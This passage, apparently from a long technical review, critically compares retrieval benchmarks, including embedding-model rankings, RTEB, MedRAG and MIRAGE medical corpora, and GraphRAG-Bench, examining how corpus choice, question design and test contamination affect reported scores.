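|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-multilingual-base | 34.0 | 43.2 | 65.4 | 56.2 |
| MedEmbed-small | 28.1 | 37.9 | 65.7 | 56.8 |
| stella_en_400M_v5 | 26.8 | 34.5 | 69.5 | 49.1 |
| snowflake-arctic-v1.5 | 9.1 | 11.8 | 44.0 | 21.1 |
| snowflake-arctic-m-long | 8.7 | 13.3 | 32.3 | 24.6 |
| rubert-tiny-turbo | 0.2 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 13.0 |

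The same three retrievers lead on every collection, and each ranks first on at least one. The rank correlation between any two collections ranges from 0.71 to 0.94, though rankings agree more easily when retrievers differ this much in quality. MedEmbed, a medical model, ranks second on both video game collections, so its good medical scores may not depend much on medical knowledge.

Shen and colleagues see the low scores as a sign that retrievers struggle with specialised text. But they did not test a general collection in the same way, and scores vary widely among the specialised ones. They also left out BM25, which beat a dense retriever on DomainRAG's admissions pages.

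Their training experiments cast some doubt on specialised vocabulary as the explanation. The researchers trained retrievers on artificial questions about a collection of documents, then tested them on questions for which the documents might contain only some of the clues. Training on Mayo Clinic pages raised snowflake-arctic-v1.5's score on that collection from 36.2 to 67.0. Training on a wiki about the Zelda video games instead raised it to 56.6, about two-thirds of the same gain. The Zelda wiki can't have taught the retriever much medicine, so the retriever probably learned to handle this type of question. The other retrievers tested this way gained less from the Zelda training. For stella, the gain was only a third of the gain from training on the medical pages.

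How well a retriever performed with only general training also did not determine how good it could become. On the Drugs.com questions, snowflake-arctic-m-long scored 18.9 before further training, far below the leaders, and 75.5 afterwards, the highest of all six. An organisation that plans to train a retriever on its own documents should therefore compare the candidates after training.

### RTEB: public and private test sets

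Some of the drop from MTEB to FinMTEB could come from developers tuning their models to MTEB. They can train on its public datasets or repeatedly adjust a model until its score improves. The two models with the highest MTEB scores also lost the most points on FinMTEB, as one would expect if their MTEB scores were inflated. Chance would have a similar effect, since the highest score on any test is usually partly due to luck.

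The Retrieval Embedding Benchmark (RTEB) is designed to detect such inflation. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) lists 20 public datasets and 13 private ones, mostly in law, finance, healthcare and programming. Only the benchmark's maintainers can run models on the private datasets. If a model does much worse on these than on the public ones, it may have learned the public tests. Hugging Face, which hosts the leaderboard, reports that some models already show "a notable drop".

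A drop could also have other causes. Seven of the 13 private sets are in German, French or Japanese, compared with three of the 20 public sets, not counting one multilingual set. A reader of the announcement noticed that models trained only on English did worse on the private sets. To separate the effect of language from that of familiarity, an evaluator would need public and private sets that match in language, field and type of question.

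Models could also have seen some of the material in the private sets during training, even without access to the private versions. One set reuses TAT-QA, a public set of questions about financial tables, and another includes FiQA. Both are also in FinMTEB. A third pairs French trivia questions with Wikipedia text.

Hugging Face also acknowledges that about half of RTEB's datasets began as question-answering tests, whose wording may favour keyword search, as SQuAD's may.

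### Legal and medical rankings

Butler, Butler and Malec (2025), in *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)*, tested 21 models on ten legal datasets and found that some ranked very differently than on MTEB. Google's Gemini Embedding was first on MTEB and seventh on MLEB, while Voyage 3.5 rose from 23rd to third. These are two selected examples, so they do not show how well the full rankings agree. The researchers' company, Isaacus, sells the model that came first on MLEB, with 86.0 points against 85.7 for Voyage 3 Large.

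Butler and colleagues attribute the leaders' success to legal training, but Voyage Law 2, an older model built for legal search, came eighth, behind general models such as Qwen3 Embedding 8B. Butler and colleagues also inspected two sets of Indian legal cases and statutes and found many queries paired with irrelevant passages. RTEB includes both sets and describes their labels as high quality. Faulty labels in a specialised benchmark could change the order of models for reasons unrelated to the law.

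*UK-PRBENCH* (Premasiri and Ranasinghe, 2026) found only a small advantage for legal models. It tested five leading models from MTEB and three from the legal benchmark on paragraphs from British judgments. For each paragraph, the models had to find the earlier paragraph it cited among 8,739 candidates. The best legal model, dinghy-law-4b, and a general model of the same size, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, each ranked the right paragraph first for 40% of the 4,403 test queries. When the researchers added the neighbouring paragraphs, the legal model led 30% to 27%.

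Further training on the British cases changed scores much more, raising some and lowering others. The small general model nomic-embed-text-v1.5 rose from 29% to 54%, the best result on single paragraphs, while Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B fell from 36% to 3%. The same training settings evidently did not suit every model. Plain BERT, a general language model from 2018, reached 42% after this training, while a version with earlier legal training reached only 30%.

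Medical results also depend on the kind of training. *Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine* (2025) introduces a medical model that did best on every type of task. But SciBERT, which was trained on scientific papers, averaged 0.36, about the same as plain BERT, while general embedding models averaged 0.49 to 0.53.

A search model can also be too specialised. *CardioEmbed* (2025) describes a cardiology model that ranked the correct text first for 99.6% of cardiology queries. On NFCorpus, a general medical search test, the model scored only 0.20 out of 1 on a measure that rewards placing relevant results near the top. The two measures are not directly comparable, but a hospital could not infer from the cardiology score how well the model would search its non-cardiology records.

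## MedRAG: medical questions answered from Wikipedia and from medical sources

MedRAG is a toolkit for answering medical questions from a choice of document collections. Its main experiment runs the same system on the same questions, but changes the corpus between Wikipedia, textbooks and research papers. This tests whether Wikipedia can supply specialised knowledge. None of the questions come from Wikipedia, so the experiment doesn't test whether Wikipedia is a fair source of test questions.

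### The questions and the sources

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, introduced MedRAG together with MIRAGE, a test of 7,663 multiple-choice questions from five existing sets:

| Question set | Questions | Choices | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med | 1,089 | 4 | Six medical and biological subjects in MMLU, a general knowledge test |
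| MedQA-US | 1,273 | 4 | US medical licensing exams |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 4 | Indian medical entrance exams |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 3 | Abstracts of research papers |
| BioASQ | 618 | 2 | Biomedical research papers |

MMLU-Med, MedQA and MedMCQA consist of exam questions about established medical knowledge. Many MedQA questions describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or treatment. The questions in PubMedQA and BioASQ are about research findings. For example, one PubMedQA question is whether mitochondria play a role in reshaping lace plant leaves as their cells die (quoted in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, a 2025 review of medical benchmarks by Sayed and Schuldt). PubMedQA normally supplies the abstract that answers the question, but Xiong and colleagues removed the abstract so that the system had to find it.

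They prepared four sources:

- 23.9 million abstracts from PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers
- about 9,300 articles from StatPearls, a reference work for clinicians
- 18 medical textbooks
- 6.5 million Wikipedia articles

A fifth corpus, MedCorp, combines all four, and Wikipedia supplies 55% of its passages.

The system searched with BM25 and three dense retrievers, then merged their rankings. Each passage d received the score Σ 1/(c + rank(d)) over the retrievers, where c is a constant, so passages that several retrievers ranked highly were placed near the top of the merged list. The search used only the question, because a real user would not supply answer choices. The model then received 32 passages along with the question and its choices.

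### Accuracy by source

GPT-3.5 had these scores, in per cent:

| Source | MMLU-Med | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 72.9 | 65.0 | 55.3 | 36.0 | 74.3 |
| Wikipedia | 73.2 | 65.0 | 54.5 | 31.0 | 72.0 |
| Textbooks | 75.8 | 66.1 | 55.6 | 30.4 | 60.7 |
| StatPearls | 73.8 | 65.1 | 53.8 | 30.6 | 59.7 |
| PubMed | 73.4 | 64.7 | 54.8 | 67.2 | 88.5 |
| All four | 75.5 | 66.6 | 58.0 | 67.4 | 90.3 |

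The source made little difference on the exam questions. Averaged over the three exam sets, GPT-3.5 scored 64.4% with no retrieval, 64.2% with Wikipedia, 65.8% with textbooks and 66.7% with all the sources combined. If we treat the scores as independent, the 95% interval for the textbooks' lead over Wikipedia runs from −0.3 to 3.4 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

On the research questions, PubMed was the only single source that helped, by 31 points on PubMedQA and 14 on BioASQ. Xiong and colleagues expected this, because the questions come from papers in PubMed. For 79.6% of the PubMedQA questions, the search ranked the original abstract first. StatPearls and the textbooks are medical sources too, but they did no better than Wikipedia on PubMedQA and much worse on BioASQ. Evidently, a specialised corpus helped with these questions only if it contained the particular study.

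Searching the wrong source could make GPT-3.5 less accurate than using no retrieval. On BioASQ, retrieving from textbooks lowered its accuracy by almost 14 points. On PubMedQA, it scored about 31% with Wikipedia, textbooks or StatPearls, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing. It may have answered "maybe" whenever the passages did not mention the study.

The choice of retriever also affected the comparison. When the system merged results from only BM25 and MedCPT, a dense retriever trained on PubMed searches, Wikipedia raised the BioASQ score to 76.2%, above the score with no retrieval. A source can therefore look less useful than it is because a retriever searches it poorly.

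### Why the average overstates the benefit

Xiong and colleagues report that MedRAG improved accuracy by up to 18%. That figure is the relative increase for GPT-3.5, whose average accuracy over the five question sets rose from 60.7% to 71.6% with the combined corpus. The two research sets account for 87% of that rise. They contain only 15% of the questions, but the average gives each set equal weight.

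The weighting matters even more for GPT-4. With retrieval, its average rose by 6.5 points, from 73.4% to 80.0%, although its accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points on each of the three exam sets. If every question counts equally, the gain is only 0.4 points. On MedQA, retrieval lowered the scores of five of the six models.

The number of passages also affected scores. GPT-3.5 tended to do worse on the exam questions with eight or fewer passages than with none. On PubMedQA, one passage was enough for a high score and adding more lowered it, as expected when a single abstract contains the answer.

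### Textbooks and a medical subset of Wikipedia

Frisoni, Cocchieri and colleagues (2024), in *To Generate or to Retrieve?*, compared medical textbooks with MedWiki, a collection of 293,593 medical articles from Wikipedia. They tested two small models on the US MedQA questions:

| Model | No retrieval | MedWiki | Textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-β 7B | 49.6% | 50.4% | 51.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 37.2% | 37.2% | 37.9% |

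The textbooks' advantage is about 13 of 1,273 questions for Zephyr and about nine for Llama 2. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so these differences are too small to show that either source is better.

Frisoni and colleagues take the result as support for using MedWiki. But MedWiki's creators chose its articles by searching Wikipedia for every answer option in MedQA and MedMCQA. An organisation could not tailor a corpus in this way to questions its users have yet to ask. Tailoring does not explain the whole result, though, because MedWiki also raised Zephyr's score from 60.5% to 66.9% on the medical parts of MMLU, whose answer options were not used to choose the articles.

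The near-tie on exam questions could have several causes. Frisoni and colleagues suggest that these questions require broad knowledge rather than excerpts from specialised papers. Facts every medical graduate must know are likely to appear in Wikipedia as well as in textbooks. The difficulty may also lie in reasoning from symptoms to a diagnosis, which no single passage supplies. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) offers this explanation for a similar result. Textbook passages produced no significant gain for two four-billion-parameter models, whereas replacing the general model with a medically trained one added 6.8 points.

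Another experiment by Frisoni and colleagues suggests that much of the necessary knowledge is already in models' memory. They had PMC-LLaMA, a medical model, write background passages without searching. These passages raised Zephyr's MedQA score to 59.7%, eight points above its score with textbooks. The comparison is biased towards the generated passages, because PMC-LLaMA had been trained on other MedQA questions and was given the answer choices when writing some of the passages.

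The near-tie could also mean that neither source helped much. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on four retrieval sources: PubMed, textbooks, a collection of patients' questions with doctors' replies, and Yahoo Answers, a public question-and-answer site. Qwen2.5-72B averaged 85.6% over three exam sets without retrieval, 84.3% with PubMed, 84.9% with textbooks and 84.0% with Yahoo Answers. Only two of the 20 combinations of model and source beat the same model without retrieval, both by half a point or less.

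Few doctors would accept Yahoo Answers as a substitute for PubMed. If a model gets similar exam scores when retrieving from either one, then similar scores with Wikipedia and textbooks do not show that Wikipedia is an equally good medical source.

### MRAG and the conflicting results for Wikipedia

In January 2026, Li and Zhu published *MRAG*, a broader benchmark with 14,816 test items in English and Chinese. The items come from 13 datasets, including the five in MIRAGE. The others cover traditional Chinese medicine, extracting facts from medical texts, identifying how two medical entities are related, and writing long answers to patients' questions.

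Li and Zhu also changed the corpus while keeping the questions fixed. On MedQA, GPT-3.5 scored 67.0% with their medical corpus of PubMed, StatPearls and textbooks, and 63.6% with Wikipedia. On PubMedQA, it scored 68.5% with the medical corpus and 57.4% with Wikipedia. With Bing web search, it scored 66.3% on MedQA and 60.2% on PubMedQA. Adding Wikipedia to the medical corpus made almost no difference.

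The medical corpus did better, as expected, but the results for Wikipedia conflict with the earlier ones:

| GPT-3.5's source | PubMedQA, Xiong and colleagues | PubMedQA, Li and Zhu | MedQA, Xiong and colleagues | MedQA, Li and Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 36.0% | 36.7% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| Wikipedia | 31.0% | 57.4% | 65.0% | 63.6% |
| All sources | 67.4% | 68.7% | 66.6% | 67.3% |

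Adding Wikipedia passages lowered GPT-3.5's PubMedQA score by five points in one study and raised it by almost 21 in Li and Zhu's. Both studies used the same 500 questions and Wikipedia collections of the same size. Li and Zhu used a different retriever, supplied eight passages instead of 32, and had the model review its first answer. If their prompt made GPT-3.5 less likely to answer "maybe", its score could have risen even if the passages helped little. Counting how often it chose each answer would test this.

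Some scores in *MRAG* may not be new measurements. For two medical models, MEDITRON and PMC-LLaMA, 15 of the 20 scores on the MIRAGE sets are within 0.1 points of those Xiong and colleagues reported. Independent runs with different retrievers and prompts would be unlikely to agree so closely.

For the long answers, GPT-4 compared pairs of responses, and Li and Zhu converted the results into ratings. Retrieval raised the ratings for usefulness and reasoning. Li and Zhu write that retrieval also improved medical knowledge, but in their table the knowledge ratings fall sharply for both models (from 1,062 to 696 for GPT-4o).

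### Answers graded by clinicians

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) recruited 18 medical experts to examine each stage of retrieval-augmented generation. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered 100 questions from real patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with and without retrieval. With retrieval, the models received 16 passages per question from a corpus of PubMed, StatPearls, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia. The experts made 80,502 judgements.

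They found that only 22% of the passages supported any statement that a good answer had to include, and that 31% of the questions had no relevant passage. For the exam-style questions, only 15% of the passages were relevant. Long patient descriptions may make it hard for a retriever to identify what the question is about. This difficulty could also help explain why changing the source has so little effect on exam scores.

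The models then selected poorly from the retrieved passages. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per question. With retrieval, the share of its answers with no factual error fell from 68% to 62%, and Llama's share fell by one percentage point from 39.5%. The share of answers that included every essential statement fell by 2.5 points for both models.

With only 200 questions, drops this small could be due to chance. If we treat GPT-4o's two scores as independent, the 95% interval for its six-point drop runs from about −3 to 15 points. Two experts judging the same statement also agreed only moderately on whether it was true. The study is therefore better evidence that retrieval failed to help than that it did harm.

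Both general and medical sources can mislead the models. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Llama described the comic-book character Poison Ivy because the retriever had found passages about her, probably from Wikipedia, the only general source in the corpus. GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of Advil, apparently because several retrieved studies had used that dose for other purposes.

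Kim and colleagues then tried to fix these problems by training a filter on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages, and by using the model's first answer as a new search query. With both changes, Llama's accuracy rose from 52.8% without retrieval to 64.8% on MedMCQA, and from 67.2% to 76.2% on MedQA. GPT-4o gained 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, a harder set, but nothing on MedQA or MMLU. These are the best results from testing six different numbers of passages, so they somewhat overstate what a user could expect.

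### Public exams and current models

Medicine is a specialised subject, but models have already learned most of the material in its exams. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 95.8% of the US MedQA questions correctly, and more than 91% in every medical subject of MMLU. If it achieved the MedQA score without documents, retrieval could add at most 4.2 points, or about 53 questions. MedQA would also be worse on SeedRG's "leakage error" measure than the Wikipedia-based HotpotQA, where GPT-5 scored 50% without documents.

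The questions are also public. MedQA has about 61,000 questions from exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, and MedMCQA has more than 194,000, some with explanations. Sayed and Schuldt warn that developers may unintentionally include such questions in training data. A high score does not prove this happened, because a model could have learned the same medicine from textbooks.

How familiar a question is also depends on the model. PMC-LLaMA, which was trained on 4.8 million academic papers, scored 55.8% on PubMedQA without retrieval, compared with GPT-4's 39.6%. Retrieval raised GPT-4's score by 31 points and PMC-LLaMA's by only 0.2. PMC-LLaMA may already have learned more of the research in training. Its context window also holds only 2,048 tokens, while 32 passages from the combined corpus total about 7,000 tokens on average, so they could not all have fit.

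The newest OpenAI model in these retrieval comparisons is GPT-4o, from 2024. In Li and Zhu's results, retrieval raised its PubMedQA score from 57.2% to 78.3% but changed its average on the three exam sets by only 0.6 points. Its MedQA score rose from 86.5% to 89.3%. But in Kim and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored 92.2% on MedQA without retrieval, and ordinary retrieval lowered that score, so the MedQA gain in Li and Zhu's results may partly reflect a weak baseline.

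Baselines vary even more for small models. Without retrieval, Llama 3.1 8B scored 67% on MedQA in Kim and colleagues' study and 84% in Nourbakhsh and colleagues' study. Differences in prompts or test procedures can evidently affect scores far more than the choice of corpus does, so a gain from retrieval means little unless the same study also reports a strong result without retrieval.

Training a model to search can make retrieval more useful. In *Med-R³* (2025), a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained this way scored 75.9% on the US MedQA questions with retrieval and 69.4% without. The *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) also reports that retrieval still gives the best results on exam-style questions, and that it particularly helps with uncommon subjects and recently changed safety warnings. These observations come from a product in use, not a controlled comparison, but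 they identify facts that a model is less likely to know. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation in which six leading models did poorly on questions about newly approved drugs. Such questions would test retrieval better than old licensing exams do.

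## GraphRAG-Bench: graph-based retrieval tested on specialised texts

Two benchmarks share the name GraphRAG-Bench. Both test graph-based retrieval, in which a program turns the corpus into a network of linked facts before anyone searches it. *When to Use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses questions about old novels and cancer treatment guidelines, while *GraphRAG-Bench* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses computer science textbooks. Both teams argue that HotpotQA and similar datasets cannot show what graphs are good for. If they are right, a test based on Wikipedia could lead an organisation to choose the wrong search method even if the model answered nothing from memory.

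### How graph-based retrieval works

Xiang and colleagues give a typical multi-hop question: who founded the company Kjaer Weis, and in which city was this person born? The answer might be split across two passages, one that names the founder and another that gives the founder's birthplace without mentioning the company.

Plain retrieval compares the question with each passage separately. It should find the first passage easily, because that passage names the company. The second has little in common with the question except the mention of a birthplace, which many passages about other people also contain.

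A graph-based system prepares the corpus differently:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads each passage and lists the entities and relations in it, such as "company, founded by, founder" and "founder, born in, city".
2. **Link.** The program merges mentions of the same entity, so the founder becomes one node with links to both the company and the city.
3. **Search.** When a question arrives, the system matches its entities to nodes and follows the links from there.
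4. **Generate.** The system gives the generator the relations it found, the passages they came from, or both.

HippoRAG, which did well on SeedRG's rewritten questions, searches with a method called personalised PageRank. It scores each entity by the share of time a random walker would spend there. The walker starts at the company and at each step either follows a random link or jumps back to the company. If the graph contains only these three entities and the walker jumps back half the time, the company scores 7/12, the founder 4/12 and the city 1/12. HippoRAG scores a relation by adding the scores of its two entities, and a passage by adding the scores of its relations. The passage about the founder's birthplace therefore scores 5/12, while one about somebody with no link to the company scores zero.

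*In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework* (Zhou, Su et al., 2025) compares 12 graph-based methods. Microsoft's GraphRAG groups closely linked entities into communities and has a language model write a report on each. Its local search collects entities, passages and reports related to the question, while its global search uses only the reports. RAPTOR groups similar passages instead of extracting entities, summarises each group, then groups and summarises the summaries to form a tree.

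Graph extraction can leave out the fact needed to answer a question. In *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) found only 65.8% of HotpotQA's answer entities in a graph built by GPT-4o-mini. A system that gave the generator only the extracted relations had an F1 of 25.0 on HotpotQA, compared with 60.0 for plain retrieval. Most of the better methods therefore also give the generator original passages.

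### The case against HotpotQA

Xiao and colleagues criticise HotpotQA and similar datasets because the questions cover common knowledge that was probably in models' training data, require at most a few explicit steps, and have short answers. Xiang and colleagues agree that the questions are too simple, and classify 78.2% of those in HotpotQA as fact retrieval.

They also object to the text itself. They write that Wikipedia and news articles have "low information density" and too few explicit connections for a graph to exploit. Their measurements only partly support this:

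| Corpus | Entities per 1,000 tokens | Relations per 1,000 tokens | Links per entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 39.3 | 12.7 | 0.65 |
| MultiHop-RAG (news) | 10.1 | 3.8 | 0.76 |
| UltraDomain (mostly textbooks) | 170.6 | 73.2 | 0.86 |
| Their novels | 19.6 | 20.9 | 2.27 |
| Their medical guidelines | 11.8 | 6.2 | 1.05 |

Measured by entities per token, HotpotQA is twice as dense as the novels and more than three times as dense as the guidelines. The new corpora have more links per entity, a figure roughly equal to twice the number of relations divided by the number of entities. A text can therefore have a low value because it names many things. HotpotQA has twice as many relations per 1,000 tokens as the guidelines, but its value is lower because it has far more entities. UltraDomain's low value shows that specialised text is not necessarily well connected.

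### Novels and cancer guidelines

Xiang and colleagues chose lesser-known novels from before the twentieth century, to limit what models would remember, and guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network in the United States. Only the guidelines belong to a specialised field. The 4,076 questions have four levels:

- **Fact retrieval** asks for a single fact, such as the region of France where Mont St Michel is.
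- **Complex reasoning** requires several linked facts.
- **Contextual summary** asks for an overview, such as the role a character plays for a group of visitors.
- **Creative generation** asks for a new text based on the facts, such as a newspaper report of a scene.

The Mont St Michel question shows that an obscure source can contain well-known facts. The results tables include no scores for models answering without documents, so they do not show how many questions the models could answer from memory.

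The accuracy figures below are for GPT-4o-mini as the generator. Reranking means a second model reorders the retrieved passages. HippoRAG2 is a later version of HippoRAG whose graph includes passages as well as phrases.

| Text and question type | Plain | Plain, reranked | HippoRAG2 | Microsoft GraphRAG, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels, fact retrieval | 58.8 | 60.9 | 60.1 | 49.3 |
| Novels, reasoning | 41.4 | 42.9 | 53.4 | 50.9 |
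| Novels, summary | 50.1 | 51.3 | 64.1 | 64.4 |
| Novels, creative | 41.5 | 38.3 | 48.3 | 39.1 |
| Guidelines, fact retrieval | 63.7 | 64.7 | 66.3 | 38.6 |
| Guidelines, reasoning | 57.6 | 58.6 | 62.0 | 47.0 |
| Guidelines, summary | 63.7 | 65.8 | 63.1 | 41.9 |
| Guidelines, creative | 58.9 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 53.1 |

Three-quarters of each score measures factual agreement with the reference answer, and one quarter measures similarity between embeddings. A wrong answer on the right subject therefore earns some credit, so these figures are not percentages of correct answers.

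On the novels, HippoRAG2 scored 10 to 13 points higher than plain retrieval with reranking on every type of question except fact retrieval. On the guidelines, it scored three points higher on reasoning and seven higher on creative tasks, but lower on summaries. The graph therefore helped less on the specialised text. Microsoft's local search did worse than plain retrieval on every type of question about the guidelines.

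Which method does better on summaries also depends on the metric. When Xiang and colleagues measured the share of required facts each summary included, plain retrieval with reranking beat HippoRAG2 by 83.6% to 70.8% on the novels and by 78.5% to 46.1% on the guidelines.

The near-tie on simple facts did not hold with another generator. When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the answers, the Fast-GraphRAG method scored 60.1 on fact questions about the novels, compared with 46.7 for plain retrieval with reranking.

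Finding more evidence did not always produce better answers. On reasoning questions about the novels, the original HippoRAG found 88% of the necessary evidence, compared with 64% for plain retrieval with reranking, but HippoRAG's answers scored lower, at 38.5. *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (2026), which compares nine RAG set-ups on partly structured data, also reports that wider retrieval does not improve answers in proportion.

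Xiang and colleagues claim that plain retrieval gets much worse as the corpus grows, with its reasoning score falling from 58.6 on a single novel to 43.2 on the whole collection. But all four plain-retrieval scores for the single novel are identical to those for the medical guidelines, so someone probably copied the wrong row. The reasoning score rose slightly between the medium-sized and full collections, from 41.3 to 43.2.

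HippoRAG2 achieved its gains with prompts only slightly longer than those of plain retrieval. On the novels, its prompts averaged about 1,000 tokens, compared with about 900 for plain retrieval and 39,000 for Microsoft's local search. For Microsoft's global search, the average is 331,000 tokens in a table but at most 40,000 in the text, so the true figure is unclear. Building the graph takes additional tokens. For one novel of 56,000 tokens, HippoRAG2 used 330,000 tokens and Microsoft's system used 655,000.

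### Computer science textbooks

Xiao and colleagues collected 20 textbooks, with about seven million words, and 1,018 university-level questions that experts had screened and refined. The levels of difficulty in the other GraphRAG-Bench have no equivalent here. The questions instead come in five formats. GPT-4o-mini had these accuracy scores:

| Format | No retrieval | BM25 | RAPTOR | HippoRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
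| Fill in the blank | 74.3 | 74.3 | 76.7 | 70.5 |
| Multiple choice | 81.1 | 78.8 | 80.7 | 80.2 |
| Select all that apply | 76.7 | 71.2 | 77.5 | 74.3 |
| True or false | 76.0 | 84.5 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| Open-ended | 52.2 | 50.0 | 54.8 | 56.1 |
| All questions | 70.7 | 71.7 | 73.6 | 72.6 |

The model scored 70.7 without the textbooks, so the benchmark has the same fault that Xiao and colleagues found in HotpotQA. Guessing raises the scores on some question formats, but not the 74.3 on fill-in-the-blank questions.

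Retrieval had so little room to help that the systems are hard to tell apart. RAPTOR, the best of nine graph methods, led BM25 by 1.9 points. If we treat the scores as independent, the 95% interval for this lead runs from about −2 to 6 points. Xiao and colleagues compared the graph methods only with keyword search. RAPTOR searches with embeddings, so an ordinary dense retriever might have done as well.

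Graph retrieval helped most clearly on open-ended questions, where HippoRAG led BM25 by six points. On true-or-false questions, BM25 beat all nine graph methods. In mathematics, every graph method did worse than the model alone, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to retrieved explanations that did not match the steps of the problem.

A language model also graded the reasoning behind each answer. The average grade was 55.5 without retrieval, 59.2 with BM25 keyword search and 60.9 with HippoRAG, so BM25 achieved about two-thirds of HippoRAG's improvement. BM25 also doesn't require building a graph, which used 10 million tokens for RAPTOR, 33 million for HippoRAG and 80 million for Microsoft's GraphRAG.

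### Does the order of methods change?

Zhou and colleagues reimplemented their 12 methods in one framework and ran them with Llama 3 8B on 11 datasets. Six systems, including plain retrieval, appear in both their HotpotQA results and the tests on novels and guidelines:

| Method | HotpotQA | Novels | Guidelines | Textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 55.3 | 43.2 | 57.1 | 73.6 |
| Plain retrieval | 50.8 | 47.9 | 61.0 | 71.7 (BM25) |
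| HippoRAG | 50.3 | 44.8 | 59.1 | 72.6 |
| Fast-GraphRAG | 43.2 | 52.0 | 64.1 | not tested |
| LightRAG | 35.6 | 45.1 | 62.6 | 71.2 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local | 33.1 | 50.9 | 45.2 | 72.5 |

Only RAPTOR beat plain retrieval on HotpotQA, but it came last of 13 systems on the novels. The rank correlation with HotpotQA was −0.6 for the novels and about zero for the guidelines. On the textbooks, the four graph methods ranked in the same order as on HotpotQA, except that LightRAG and Microsoft's system swapped places.

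Han and colleagues got different results in another study of HotpotQA, which used passages of about 256 tokens and the same embedding model for every method. HippoRAG2 had the highest F1, at 63.0, followed by Microsoft's local search (61.7), RAPTOR (61.3), plain retrieval (60.0) and Microsoft's global search (45.2). HippoRAG2 also came first on both the novels and the guidelines. The rank correlation between these five methods' results on HotpotQA and their results on the novels is 0.7, and for the guidelines it is 0.6.

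Whether the order changes therefore depends on which HotpotQA results one uses. Microsoft's local search was 18 points behind plain retrieval in one study and two points ahead in the other. The model that builds the graph may explain part of this difference, since Han and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini. When Zhou and colleagues replaced Llama 3 8B with GPT-4o-mini on the same news texts and questions, HippoRAG rose from 53.8% to 67.7% and overtook RAPTOR, which rose from 56.1% to 60.6%.

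Zhou and colleagues also asked broad questions about collections on agriculture, computer science and law. GPT-4o wrote 125 questions for each collection and chose the better of two answers. On agriculture, RAPTOR beat plain retrieval in 70% of comparisons, and Microsoft's global search did so in 62%. Fast-GraphRAG, which came second on the guidelines, won 15% of its comparisons with plain retrieval. The global search used about 449,000 tokens and took 12 minutes per question, compared with 5,000 tokens and 17 seconds for plain retrieval.

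Such preferences are weak evidence. Han and colleagues found that a language model's choice between two summaries could depend heavily on which came first. When *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025) corrected for biases in the grader and used questions more closely related to the texts, the gains of three graph methods were "much more moderate than reported previously".

### WildGraphBench: the pages that Wikipedia cites

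In *WildGraphBench*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept Wikipedia as the source of questions but replaced the documents to be searched. They chose heavily referenced articles on 12 broad topics and built the corpus from the web pages these articles cite, including news stories, blogs and official reports. They left in the pages' menus and other clutter. The reference answers are statements from the Wikipedia articles, which a language model tidied up.

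The benchmark has 667 questions based on a statement with one source, 191 that need at least two sources together, and 339 that ask for a summary of a section. GPT-4o-mini had these scores:

| Method | One source, accuracy | Several sources, accuracy | Summary, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dense retrieval | 66.9% | 35.1% | 15.8 |
| BM25 | 41.4% | 20.9% | 12.7 |
| HippoRAG2 | 71.5% | 39.3% | 13.4 |
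| LightRAG | 61.3% | 40.8% | 14.6 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, global | 56.5% | 47.6% | 13.8 |
| Fast-GraphRAG | 35.8% | 25.7% | 10.6 |

Microsoft's global search led plain retrieval by 12.6 points on questions that need several sources, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 22. HippoRAG2's smaller leads could be due to chance. Plain retrieval was best on summaries, where the score rises as a summary covers more of the facts in a Wikipedia section. This agrees with its high coverage on the novels and guidelines.

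Some of the detailed results conflict. For single-source questions about people, BM25 scores 74% in one table and 52% in another. The overall results match the lower figure. Humans scored 72% on multi-source questions about people, well above any of the systems.

Wang and colleagues also built graphs of several corpora with the same program. HotpotQA had 1.5 links per entity, the novels and guidelines together had 1.9, and the cited web pages had 3.1. This gap between HotpotQA and its proposed replacements is much smaller than the one Xiang and colleagues measured. General web pages can be better connected than specialised texts, at least when many of them discuss the same subject.

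### Question type or text?

Xiang and colleagues changed the text, the type of question and the way the questions were written at the same time, so a gain on the new benchmarks could come from any of these changes.

The way GraphRAG-Bench's questions were written may favour graph-based retrieval. GPT-4.1 extracted entities and relations from the texts, and a language model then wrote questions from parts of the resulting graph. Each reasoning question about the novels had to use at least three relations, preferably non-adjacent ones. No question could be based on a fact that the extraction missed, and the links needed for an answer were usually ones that a language model could extract. Questions written by readers might depend on facts or links that a language model would miss.

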